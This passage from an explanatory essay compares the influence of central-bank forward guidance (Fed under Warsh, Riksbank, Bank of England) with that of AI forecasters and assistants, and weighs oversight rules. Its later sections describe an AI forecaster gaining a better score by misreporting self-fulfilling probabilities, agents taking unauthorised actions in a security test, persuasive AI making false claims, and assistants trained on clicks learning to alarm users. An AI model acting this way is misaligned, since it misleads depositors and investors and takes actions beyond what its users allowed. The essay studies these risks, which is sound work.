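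Three of his twelve recommendations are most relevant here. He advised the Bank to give less prominence to its central forecast, which assumes that interest rates will follow the path investors expect, even when the Bank's policymakers disagree with that path. He also advised it to abolish its fan charts, which show uncertainty as widening coloured bands, because he thought they told the public little, and to publish alternative scenarios alongside the main forecast.

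A central bank can publish scenarios to show how it would respond to events without promising anything about dates. Suppose its central case has inflation returning to 2 per cent with the policy rate at 4 per cent, and it also publishes a scenario in which wages keep rising quickly and the rate has to go to 5 per cent. If wages do rise quickly, lenders can raise their rates before the bank acts, and nobody can accuse the bank of breaking its word. In Australia, a scenario like this might have shown borrowers what would happen if inflation came back early. But the method depends on forecasters thinking of the right scenario, and few people in early 2021 would have chosen one with inflation of 11 per cent.

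The Bank accepted the recommendations. In November 2024 it described three cases for how persistent inflation might be, and in May 2025 it published figures for one scenario with weaker demand and another with more stubborn inflation. Since November 2025 the minutes have included each policymaker's explanation of their vote. Bernanke left open whether the Bank should publish its own expected interest-rate path, as Sweden's central bank does, and by November 2025 the Bank had not done so. Judging whether accuracy has improved will take several more years of forecasts.

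The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee thought a review commissioned by the Bank was not enough. In November 2023 the committee recommended that Parliament examine the Bank's remit, operations and performance every five years.

### A Swedish rate path that investors disbelieved

In September 2011 the policy rate of Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, was 2 per cent. The Riksbank's published forecast was that the rate would rise over the next three years, while market prices correctly implied that it would fall. The Riksbank began cutting the rate in December 2011 and had reached zero by October 2014.

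Lars Svensson, then a deputy governor, pointed out that the disagreement made the rest of the forecast inconsistent. If a bank forecasts inflation of 2 per cent assuming its policy rate will average 3 per cent, but lenders set their rates expecting the policy rate to average 2 per cent, borrowing is cheaper than the forecast assumes and inflation should come out above 2 per cent. Swedish inflation instead fell to about zero. The Riksbank must therefore have overestimated inflationary pressure by more than the gap between its forecast and the result suggests. Svensson had repeatedly voted for lower rates, and left the Riksbank in 2013.

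The Swedish parliament's finance committee commissioned a review from the American economist Marvin Goodfriend and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. In their January 2016 report, they criticised the Riksbank's interest-rate forecasts, which had repeatedly shown increases that never came. The Riksbank kept publishing forecasts and made the opposite error in February 2022, when it predicted that the first increase would come in the second half of 2024. Investors expected one much earlier, and the Riksbank raised the rate at the end of April 2022.

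Both cases probably did less harm because investors did not believe the central bank, and many borrowing costs depend on what lenders expect rather than on what the bank publishes. The Australian guidance did more damage partly because so many households trusted it.

### An early release in London

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, publishes its forecast when the finance minister finishes presenting the Budget. The document reveals the main tax and spending measures. On 26 November 2025 outsiders opened it on the OBR's website before the minister, Rachel Reeves, started her speech. News agencies reported the contents within minutes, and British government bonds and the pound swung.

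The OBR's investigation found that staff had uploaded the file in advance, believing that nobody could reach it before publication. But its web address followed the same pattern as earlier ones, so people could guess it, and a badly configured website let them open it. Some had been trying the address since early that morning. The investigation found no sign of a hostile attack, but it did find that someone had also opened the previous forecast, in March 2025, early. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December, five days after the Budget.

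In the same document, the OBR cut its forecast of long-run productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, after years in which its productivity forecasts had been too optimistic. That error had far larger consequences for the public finances than the early release, and nobody had resigned over it. A breach of release rules is easy to prove and it is clear who was in charge, whereas a wrong forecast usually has several causes and other forecasters have often made the same mistake.

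### The Federal Reserve's change in 2026

Warsh became chair of the Fed in May 2026. At his first meeting, on 16 and 17 June, the committee issued a statement with no forward guidance. The statement was 132 words long, down from 341 in April, according to *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s decision to drop forward guidance* (Rugaber, 2026). Warsh said the committee thought guidance "not well suited to the current policy conjuncture" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference*, 2026). He added that some members objected to guidance only at that time, while others objected to it in general.

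The Fed still published its dot plot, but with only 18 dots for its 19 policymakers. Warsh had encouraged his colleagues to submit projections but had not submitted one himself, saying that it did not help him conduct policy. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, reported that nine of the 18 expected higher rates by the end of the year, eight expected no change and one expected a cut. When a reporter suggested that investors were treating the dots as guidance, Warsh replied that his colleagues had filled them in with pencils that had big erasers.

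He also announced five task forces to review how the Fed works, including one on communications. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) named the leaders of the communications task force: Peter Fisher, a professor at the University of Washington; Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank; and Mervyn King, who had reviewed the Riksbank's rate path ten years earlier. Their review covers the Fed's projections, press conferences, minutes and transcripts.

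The Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point in September, to between 3.75 and 4 per cent, its first increase in three years. The new dot plot again had 18 submissions, and Reuters' *Fed forecasts see latest hike followed by another before end of year* (2026) took this as a strong sign that Warsh had abstained. In October the committee held the rate steady, and Warsh announced that it would vote on rates less often. Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains* reports that the number of voting meetings will fall from eight a year to seven in 2027 and six in 2028. The committee will still meet eight times a year, as it has since 1981, but will use the other meetings to discuss strategy.

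According to ABC Color's *La Fed modifica su calendario y no decidirá sobre tipos* (2026), the Fed's committee will not set rates at its meeting on 26 and 27 October 2027. It will therefore go nine weeks without a vote that autumn, and then ten weeks between its November meeting and the next one in January 2028. If it always moves by a quarter of a point, it can change its rate by at most 2 points a year with eight votes and 1.5 points with six.

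### Warsh's case for saying less

In his speech *In Our Time*, given at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Warsh (2026) accepted that guidance had been essential in the 2008 financial crisis, when he helped introduce it as a Fed governor. He objected that the Fed kept using it in normal times.

Warsh argues that officials who have told the public what to expect are reluctant to surprise it, even when the data change. His example is the Fed in 2021, which had said that it would keep its rate near zero until the labour market had recovered fully and inflation was on course to exceed 2 per cent for some time. It had also indicated that it would first wind down its bond purchases, which took months. Consumer prices were rising at 7.9 per cent a year before it first raised rates, in March 2022. Warsh quotes a 2026 paper by Christina and David Romer, who conclude that the episode "reinforces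 the view that forward guidance can be a barrier to reacting quickly".

The commitment Eggertsson and Woodford valued in a slump does damage if inflation rises sooner than expected. Australia's experience supports Warsh on this point, because the RBA kept to the date in its guidance for months after investors had stopped believing it.

He also argued, speaking to reporters in June, that financial prices were probably the most important source of information for central bankers, and that this information was lost when investors merely repeated what the Fed had told them. At Jackson Hole he called this a "hall-of-mirrors problem" and cited Morris and Shin's 2002 paper, although their later work on guidance and market prices is closer to his point. He wants investors to study the economy and reach their own conclusions, which the Fed can then infer from bond yields. He also cited *Anchored to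 the Dot Plot*, a 2026 paper by the Fed economist Eric Engstrom, for evidence that investors and forecasters move away from old Fed projections too slowly and so make predictable errors.

This second argument is too strong. If the Fed gives no guidance, its own words will no longer affect prices, but investors will still guess what it is going to do, as Warsh admits, and their guesses will affect prices. Bernanke and Woodford's problem therefore remains, because prices that already allow for the Fed's response to a threat show little sign of the threat.

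### Objections

Many critics accept that the Fed should promise less but want it to explain how it would respond to events. David Andolfatto, a former St. Louis Fed economist, told Rugaber that he agreed with dropping forward guidance, "but you have to replace it with a contingency plan". Warsh has refused to give one. He said at Jackson Hole that economists don't understand the economy well enough to write a reliable rule, and that forecasts meant to illustrate the Fed's likely response work better in theory than in practice.

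That is a reason to avoid a precise formula, but the bank can publish Bernanke's scenarios without one. They describe how the bank would respond under stated conditions, and it can say that it would decide differently if conditions changed. And if Bauer and Swanson are right that investors misjudge the Fed's reactions, refusing to discuss those reactions will probably cause more surprises.

Another objection is that when the chair says little, attention moves to other officials. The Fed's 18 other policymakers give frequent speeches, and George Pearkes, a strategist at Bespoke Investment Group, predicted in June that investors would follow them more closely. Events since then fit his prediction. After the October meeting, at which Warsh gave no hint about December, his colleagues signalled that persistent inflation would require further rate increases, according to The Straits Times' *Trump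 says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026). By 1 December traders had almost fully priced in an increase at the meeting on 8 and 9 December, and prediction markets put its probability at about 97 per cent, as the German market report *Fed unter Warsh* (2026) noted. Strong inflation figures in November also raised expectations of an increase, so the speeches were not the only cause. But investors were evidently still getting some guidance from officials who speak only for themselves.

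Withholding guidance can also undo the effect of higher market rates. In October Warsh suggested that earlier tightening was starting to work, and pointed to the rise in mortgage and other interest rates. But short-term bond yields fell after he declined to say what would lead to another rate increase. Ali Hassan of Thornburg Investment Management told Mint that the refusal "risks being self-defeating", because the Fed was relying on markets to keep borrowing expensive.

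The Fed's lack of guidance matters more when it votes less often. Kelty's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* summarises a New York Times report in which William English, who once ran the Fed's monetary affairs division, said that a committee that meets very often needs to explain less because its next step is never far off. "The longer the gap, the more communication does matter," he said. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, argued that clear signals could spare the Fed the larger moves or emergency meetings that long gaps make more likely, since markets can adjust in advance only if they know what worries the Fed. Fed officials seem largely to favour the new calendar because they will have more data before each vote. Australia made a similar cut for similar reasons, but it added press conferences at the same time.

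A Fed chair who publishes no forecasts is also harder to hold to account, because there are no forecast errors to examine. Warsh said at Jackson Hole that delivering on its mandate is the only true test of the Fed's credibility. But results alone are a poor test over a few years, because they depend on wars and oil prices as well as policy. If inflation is 4 per cent next year, a published forecast would let Congress see whether the Fed expected this, what it assumed about energy and how it planned to respond.

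### Did yields become more volatile?

Bond yields rose after the June meeting. The two-year yield, which closely follows expected Fed policy, was 4.05 per cent before the meeting and 4.16 per cent the next day. The ten-year yield rose from 4.43 to 4.49 per cent on the day and then fell back. The S&P 500 fell 1.2 per cent. ActionForex's *Warsh's Debut as Fed Chair UShers in a Hawkish Hold* reports that before the meeting investors expected rate increases totalling 0.2 percentage points by the end of the year, and after it they expected 0.3 points.

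The missing guidance explains little of this, because the Fed released a lot of other news at the same time. Officials' median interest rate projection for the end of 2026 rose from 3.4 to 3.8 per cent, and their median inflation forecast from 2.7 to 3.6. Bloomberg's *Fed’s Warsh Signals Revamp, But Offers Little Substance on Rates* (2026) attributed the rise in yields to these projections. The old statement had also hinted that the next move would be a cut, so investors could infer from the deletion of the guidance that a cut had become less likely. Oil prices had fallen sharply since the United States and Iran announced a deal to end their war the week before, and cheaper oil would normally lower yields.

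In July, after the Federal Reserve voted 9 to 3 to leave rates unchanged, Warsh said that some of the increases in market interest rates since the June meeting ranked in about the top tenth of the past two decades (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). He thought that reduced guidance "may have been a factor" and welcomed the change, saying that investors were "learning to play the ball, not the referee". The Fed meets eight times a year, so the top tenth covers about 16 of the intervals between meetings over two decades. Moves of this size were unusual, but they had happened before without any such change in communication. Investors were also reacting to high inflation and a surge of investment in AI.

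By 1 December the ten-year yield was above 5 per cent, more than half a point higher than before Warsh's first meeting. Pearkes had estimated in June that the loss of guidance might add about a quarter of a point to mortgage rates. The later rise in yields cannot confirm his figure, because energy costs from the Iran war had pushed up inflation, the Fed had raised its rate, investors expected another increase, and yields were also rising in Europe.

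Economists could separate these causes better by looking at how yields move in the half hour after each news release. If Warsh is right, an inflation surprise of a given size should now move two-year yields more than it did before June, while speeches by Fed officials should move them less. If Pearkes is right, the speeches should move them more. Investors always react more strongly to inflation figures when a rate increase is close, so the comparison would need to allow for that. Only about five monthly inflation reports came out between the June meeting and early December, too few for a reliable answer.

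### Who decides how much the Fed must say?

Most of the Fed's openness is voluntary. Congress requires its chair to testify twice a year, but the Fed's rate-setting committee chose to publish interest-rate projections (the "dots") and hold press conferences, and it can stop. A bill that Senator Ruben Gallego introduced in December 2025 would require a policy statement and a press conference on the day of each regular meeting, and minutes within 21 days. It would not require the Fed to publish forecasts or guidance. According to congress.wiki, the bill went to the Senate banking committee and has made no progress since.

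Voluntary disclosure also leaves gaps in the record of the Fed's dealings with the president. Donald Trump, who chose Warsh, said Warsh had phoned him on 3 December, days before the Fed was due to vote. The Fed publishes Warsh's monthly calendars, but The Straits Times reports that they omitted earlier calls that Trump had disclosed. Investors have another reason to guess at the Fed's plans when its chair says little in public and speaks privately to a president who wants lower rates.

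Brookings' *Grading Fed communications* (2026) reports that the academics and private analysts it surveyed in the spring, before the change, gave the Fed's communications a median grade of B+. About a third of them agreed with Warsh that policymakers should speak in public less often. Only 52 of the 291 people approached replied, according to Brookings' *2026 Fed comms survey* (2026), so the grade may not represent the profession's view.

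The communications task force may decide what remains of the old system. Warsh said in June that he expected most of the five task forces to finish by the end of the year. Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy* reported that they had worked out of public view until mid-November, when the Fed held a symposium on AI and the economy. The communications task force's page, the Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026), gives its remit and names its leaders, but no findings had appeared by early December. Kitco News' *Market participants are learning to play the ball, not the referee* (2026) reported in July that press conferences would continue at least through 2026.

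Thomas Hoenig, a former head of the Kansas City Fed, told the Washington Examiner's *Warsh's task forces are set to transform the Fed* that he expected "a much more limited communications framework", built mainly around the minutes. The Fed's policy depends on estimates of things nobody can observe, such as the interest rate that would keep the economy in balance, and it often has to revise them. Money and Banking's *The Fed's five task forces* suggests that the Fed publish the record of past revisions beside each current estimate. If the Fed put that interest rate at 1 per cent and its past estimates had later changed by 0.7 points on average, readers could see how uncertain the new estimate was.

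## Do AI forecasters and assistants have similar influence?

AI systems can change what people believe, which links they click and how much they give to charity, and the most popular ones reach far more people than a credit rating does. But no study seems to have shown that an AI forecast caused a default, a bank run or a change in inflation. An AI forecaster issues probabilities or predictions, while an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, answers questions in conversation and gives advice.

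A credit rating is influential because lenders respect the agency and all see the same grade, because laws and contracts refer to that grade, and because a government's ability to repay depends on what lenders do next. AI systems share only some of these features.

### Reach and authority

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT. Many people now ask assistants about money, though few ask about government bonds. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, surveyed adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some within a year. LBC's *Brits using AI to help them invest 'may not be protected'* reports that four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI tools to help them invest. Of those surveyed, 56 per cent trusted AI tools, compared with 46 per cent for the press and 29 per cent for social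 media influencers. Thirty-eight per cent thought it was fine to make an investment decision on AI information alone.

Some of this trust comes from the mistaken belief, held by 44 per cent of respondents, that the FCA regulates the information general-purpose chatbots give. COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* reports that an FCA official said in October 2026 that only 40 per cent of those using AI for advice realised they would have no recourse if it went wrong.

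Trust is lower in the population as a whole. Sheldon Mills's review for the FCA found that more than a quarter of British consumers trusted chatbots for financial advice, according to CNA's *Financial services AI dangers highlighted by regulator's review* (July 2026). These surveys also measure attitudes rather than actions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a fund and then buys it might have bought it anyway. In the FCA's survey of young adults, 86 per cent said they understood the need to check an AI tool's sources.

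### Results in forecasting tournaments

A good record could give an AI forecaster authority of its own. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts the same questions about future events to language models and to people, including superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters' average squared error, adjusted for question difficulty, was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model. The institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026. A system built by the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants in the summer 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these results probably understate what AI forecasters can do now.

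Forecasting tournaments test accuracy when forecasts have little effect on outcomes. A forecast read by a few hundred hobbyists will not change an election or a central bank's decision. An AI forecaster could therefore earn its reputation on questions whose outcomes it doesn't affect, and then become less accurate when banks and newspapers start to rely on it.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

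*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Either a person or an AI system then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, and they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

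The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, compared with about 13 for the AI systems. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed but did not close the gap.

The AI systems' main advantage was the amount they could write. They sent 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters sent 54 words after about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making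 things up.

The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the effect of AI persuasion on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. This fading matters a great deal for elections but less for bank runs, because a depositor who is persuaded for one afternoon can withdraw everything in that time.

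The experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary use. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade, while an assistant normally answers the question it receives. The participants were also paid for their conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The results show how much influence a developer or customer could gain by instructing a system to push people in one direction, but not how much assistants already do so.

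### The search experiment

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured influence in everyday use, but for search engines rather than assistants. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the page appeared. Each time one of the 85 participants searched, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The participants used Google and Bing as usual for five months and made about 57,000 clicks, almost all on Google.

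Google's first result received 43 per cent of clicks in its normal position and 24 per cent when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with shopping boxes, the combined effect of a lower position, the boxes and advertisements cut its clicks by two-thirds. Whichever result the extension put at the top received the most clicks, so if a search engine learned from clicks, they would confirm its own ranking.

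These figures give a lower bound on Google's performative power, meaning how much it can change people's behaviour by changing its ranking. For clicks on a particular result, that power is at least 27 percentage points, and larger changes to the page could reveal more. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the study with an EU competition case in mind, in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical. But the Commission's evidence from Britain showed an effect of similar size when a result dropped two places.

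An assistant that recommends one product may have more power than a search engine, because users don't see the alternatives. It may have less if users ask for alternatives or check the answer elsewhere. The search experiment doesn't show which is true, and clicking a result is a much smaller commitment than moving one's savings.

### Does everyone get the same answer?

The Mills review warned that financial firms' reliance on the same models and suppliers could lead to herding, in which many firms act alike. This could be dangerous even if the tools are no less accurate than human advisers. Suppose 1,000 depositors each ask whether their bank is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of hearing that it isn't. If they ask different advisers who judge independently, about 100 will withdraw their money, and almost never more than 150. If they all use one assistant that gives everyone the same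 answer, the average is still 100, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all 1,000 withdraw, causing a run on the bank.

Real assistants fall somewhere between these cases, because their answers vary with the wording of the question and contain some randomness. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) studied how AI agents coordinate. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), it found that large language models behaved in varied and unpredictable ways and coordinated less than Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which action earns the highest reward. A shared language model therefore doesn't guarantee herding, and the danger may be greater among firms that trade with the simpler Q-learning algorithms.

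Unlike a downgrade, an assistant's answer is private, so a user who hears that a bank is weak has no direct evidence that anyone else has heard it. People could still fear that others will withdraw their money if they assumed that everyone asks the same assistant, or if screenshots of its answer spread on social media.

### Reliance built into other systems

AI forecasts don't have the legal role that ratings do. Laws and fund guidelines can force a manager to sell a bond when its rating falls below BBB−, but they don't normally require a sale when an AI forecast worsens. This is probably the largest difference between the two today, since the certification of the rating agency Dominion in 2003 showed that official status can move bond yields without any new information.

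Reliance can also grow without a law requiring it, when companies connect an AI model to their own software. CNA cites a survey in which 81 per cent of financial firms worldwide were adopting AI to some degree, and 40 per cent were at a more advanced stage. Most used it for lower-risk back-office work, but British firms were increasingly using it for customer complaints and investment guidance. If a bank's software automatically tightens lending when a model reports higher risk, the effect on borrowers resembles that of a rating trigger, except that borrowers may not know the rule exists. The survey did not measure how many firms let a model's output determine decisions.

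### AI and expectations about interest rates

Beretta, Dianova and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based forecasting and market expectations*, consider how widely available AI might affect what people expect central banks to do. They offer a conceptual model of self-fulfilling economic prophecies driven by AI and discuss eight strategies central banks could adopt in response. The model describes what could happen, but does not measure how many investors take their expectations from AI or how far those expectations move the economy.

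To measure an assistant's influence on the bond market, researchers would need to know both the share of money that follows it and how strongly other investors react. For example, suppose investors with a fifth of the money in the market rely on the same assistant, and its forecast of the policy rate falls by one percentage point. If no one else reacts, the average expectation falls by 0.2 points. If the other investors adjust their own expectations by half the average change, the total fall is about 0.33 points.

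Even then, the forecast might make rate cuts less likely, because expected cuts stimulate spending before they happen and so give the central bank less reason to make them. The forecast is more likely to come true if the bank is afraid to disappoint investors, or if it treats falling yields as independent evidence that the economy is weak.

Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist who presented his paper at the Fed's Jackson Hole conference in August 2026, worries about the second danger. AI systems can learn how a central bank tends to react from decades of its speeches and minutes, but the bank may be unable to work out how those systems reach their decisions. The bank then can't tell how much of a movement in bond yields reflects news about the economy and how much reflects its own words. He calls this imbalance "asymmetric understanding". He describes the scenario as speculative and extreme,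 and thinks the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh such risks.

### When a false forecast scores better

An AI system trained to be accurate, like the forecaster of the biased coin, can gain by misstating a probability that its forecast affects. Developers could score an AI forecaster by its squared error. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest report gets the best expected score as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome. If an event has a fixed 20 per cent chance of happening, reporting 20 per cent gives an expected squared error of 0.16, and any other report gives a larger one.

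Now suppose the forecast affects the event, such as a bank run, so that the event's probability is 0.2 + 0.5 × the reported probability.

| Reported probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.26 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

The only self-consistent report is 40 per cent, but reporting 0 per cent gives a lower expected error. The error for 0 per cent is 0.20, of which 0.04 comes from misstating the probability and 0.16 from the uncertainty that remains when a run has a 20 per cent chance. Reporting 40 per cent states the probability correctly, but it makes the outcome harder to predict, and that uncertainty alone gives an error of 0.24. A forecaster that aims only for a low error therefore tells depositors there is no danger, although one bank in five then suffers a run.

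In this case the false report at least makes runs rarer, but a small change to the example makes them more common. If the probability of a run is 0.3 + 0.5 × the report, the honest forecast is 60 per cent, but a report of 100 per cent has the lower error, 0.20 against 0.24. Runs then happen 80 per cent of the time instead of 60, and the scoring rule does not penalise the forecaster for the damage.

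Caspar Oesterheld and his co-authors proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that under every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, there are cases in which the honest forecast does not get the best score. They also proved that under fairly general conditions it almost never does. Developers train language models with a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident errors far more severely than squared error does. In the table's example, a forecaster scored by the logarithmic rule would score best by reporting about 18 per cent, and the event would then happen about 29 per cent of the time.

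The possible error depends on the forecaster's influence. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, a theorem by Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the gap between the best-scoring report and the actual probability is at most half the slope. With a slope of 0.5 the gap can reach 25 percentage points, but with a slope of 0.02 it can't exceed 1 point. A forecaster with few readers therefore has little to gain from a false report. Special scoring rules can make the gap arbitrarily small for yes-or-no questions, but they have to penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the gap entirely.

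Developers can also train the system by treating each observed outcome as fixed and moving the next forecast towards it, without rewarding the system for having changed the outcome. Like the repeated corrections in the inflation example, this leads to an honest forecast, here 40 per cent. But when several forecasts would each come true if made, the one the system reaches still depends on where it starts.

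It is unclear how much this problem affects existing systems. Developers train language models mainly on existing text, which the models' answers can't change. When developers train a system on questions that were settled before anyone could read its forecasts, those forecasts can't have affected the outcomes either. The incentive appears when developers train a system on the results of forecasts that people have read and acted on.

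### Scoring only the forecasts nobody read

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove the incentive, which they called a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. After the system makes a forecast, a random device occasionally hides it from everyone, say one time in a hundred. Once the outcomes are known, the developers score only the hidden forecasts. Since a hidden forecast can't influence anyone, the system can't improve its score by steering events, and it gets its best score by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

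But people want to know what will happen when they do read the forecast. Suppose the risk of a bank run is 20 per cent without a forecast. The counterfactual oracle reports 20 per cent, depositors read this, and the risk rises to 30 per cent. The forecast was right only for the case in which depositors didn't see it. The method works well for outcomes that hardly respond to forecasts, such as next week's rainfall, because the two numbers are nearly the same, but the incentive to influence the outcome was weakest in those cases anyway.

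Hiding forecasts also has drawbacks. If developers hide one forecast in a hundred, they need 10,000 forecasts to get 100 hidden ones to score, and sovereign crises are too rare for that. People may also get much the same forecast from a rival system, in which case hiding one copy doesn't remove the forecast's influence.

A more speculative objection is that a system far more capable than people might work out that some answers are self-fulfilling and choose one, even though its training never rewarded this. It would need to have acquired an aim of its own, and scoring only hidden forecasts gives it no reason to prefer steering outcomes. The mismatch between hidden and published forecasts is the stronger objection because it applies even to a system that works as intended.

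### How AI answers differ from published ratings

A rating agency publishes one grade for everyone, while an assistant can tailor its answer to each user. In the theory of performative power, tailoring decisions to individuals raises a firm's power, but the experimental evidence on how much it helps persuasion is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and large experiments from 2025 in which personalisation had only small effects. The privacy of an assistant's answers probably matters more than tailoring. It weakens the panic that comes from knowing what others have been told, so a single answer has less influence on a crowd. It also prevents outsiders from seeing whether millions of people are getting the same bad advice, so an error can last longer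 than it would in a published rating.

A sovereign downgrade reaches all lenders on a Friday evening, whereas people ask an assistant questions throughout the week, which normally spreads out their reactions. In a crisis, many might react at once. If a rumour about a bank spreads one evening, thousands of depositors may ask an assistant about it within the hour, and an assistant that searches the news may repeat the rumour to all of them. They can then withdraw their money by phone, without the weekend's delay that EU rules give readers of a sovereign rating.

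No later event can prove much of the advice that assistants give right or wrong. Advice such as "you should probably move your savings" can't enter a track record the way a forecast such as "there is a 30 per cent chance of default" can. Assistants therefore lack one source of authority that rating agencies have, a long record of ratings and defaults, but bad advice also does less damage to their reputation. If enough depositors follow the advice and the bank fails, the advice will even seem correct, as the rumour did in Merton's parable.

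A developer can also change its model every few months, sometimes without users noticing. This increases the developer's potential influence, because one update can shift the answers that millions of people receive, while a rating agency changes its grades country by country. But frequent changes also make it harder for dependence to build up. A law that refers to credit ratings can last for decades, whereas a bank that has tested one model must test its replacement, and the old model's forecasting record is weaker evidence of how well the new one will forecast. If developers train the replacement on behaviour that the old model influenced, they may repeat the retraining loop that Perdomo and colleagues described, in which a model comes to fit a world it has helped to shape.

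Some AI systems act as well as forecast, which is the difference most likely to increase their influence. A rating affects a government only when lenders respond to it, but an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user, could forecast a fall in a bond's price and sell the bond itself, without having to persuade anyone. If its trades were large enough to move the price, an agent rewarded for accurate forecasts could easily make them come true. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in mid-2026 that having a person approve every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic.

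Agents can also go beyond what their users intended. Brunnermeier cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. The test measured hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, so it can't be used to estimate how often a trading agent would exceed its instructions. A firm can limit the damage by capping the size of an agent's trades, but this does little if thousands of separate agents sell the same bond at once.

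## Which oversight rules could carry over to AI?

Limits on automatic reliance carry over best from ratings to AI, because few laws or contracts refer to AI forecasts yet. Rules on commercial interests and outside review could also help, but current AI laws and pledges mostly direct reviewers to dangerous capabilities rather than the effects of ordinary answers. Published proposals have the same focus, so applying them to an assistant's influence over its users is mostly inference by analogy with ratings and central banks.

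Suppose a bank has 100,000 depositors with equal balances and can repay 20,000 of them in a day. After a rumour, 60,000 depositors ask the same assistant whether their money is safe. Nobody else withdraws. If the assistant answers that the bank is sound, 5 per cent of those who asked (3,000 people) withdraw, and the bank survives. If it advises them to move their money, 40 per cent (24,000 people) withdraw, and the bank fails. Either answer proves correct. Switching from one to the other changes the number of withdrawals by 21,000, so the assistant's performative power over the bank's depositors is at least 21 percentage points.

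### Who should have to register?

A register tells a regulator who issues influential forecasts and lets it revoke a forecaster's registration. Registration gave regulators leverage over rating agencies but brought in little new competition. In the bank example, the regulator would know whom to call that evening and could demand to see what the assistant was telling people, though registration would not change the assistant's answer.

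*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits for "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. That threshold suits dangers that grow with capability, such as cyberattacks. Influence depends more on the audience, so a modest model in a popular banking app could sway more depositors than the most advanced model. A register of influential forecasters could instead use performative power as its threshold, for instance by including any developer that could move 5 per cent of a bank's deposits by changing its model's answer. Measuring this takes experiments, so regulators would probably have to start with a rough substitute, such as the number of people who ask an assistant about money.

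The threat of removal from the register also has to be credible. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to submit to one of them, and it treats rating agencies as a warning. So many financial rules relied on ratings that regulators could hardly threaten to withdraw an agency's approved status. Regulators would find it no easier to shut down an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. But a ban can be partial, as the SEC's ban on Egan-Jones was. A regulator could similarly bar an assistant from judging the soundness of named banks but let it answer everything else. Depositors would then ask another assistant or turn to social media, so the ban would help only if those sources were more reliable.

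### Commercial interests

Suppose the developer earns €50 for every customer it refers to a rival bank. If everyone who withdraws follows the link, the developer earns €1.2 million from the warning and €150,000 from the reassurance. A ban on such fees would remove this reason to alarm people, but it would not stop an honest assistant from repeating the rumour.

Some rating agencies failed to keep sales staff away from the people who decided ratings. An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover training data and rewards as well as staff, because an assistant trained partly on clicks or revenue can learn to give warnings that increase them, even if no salesperson asks it to. Inspectors would need access to the training data and rewards. No regulator seems to have proposed this for AI answers about banks.

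### Who pays the evaluator?

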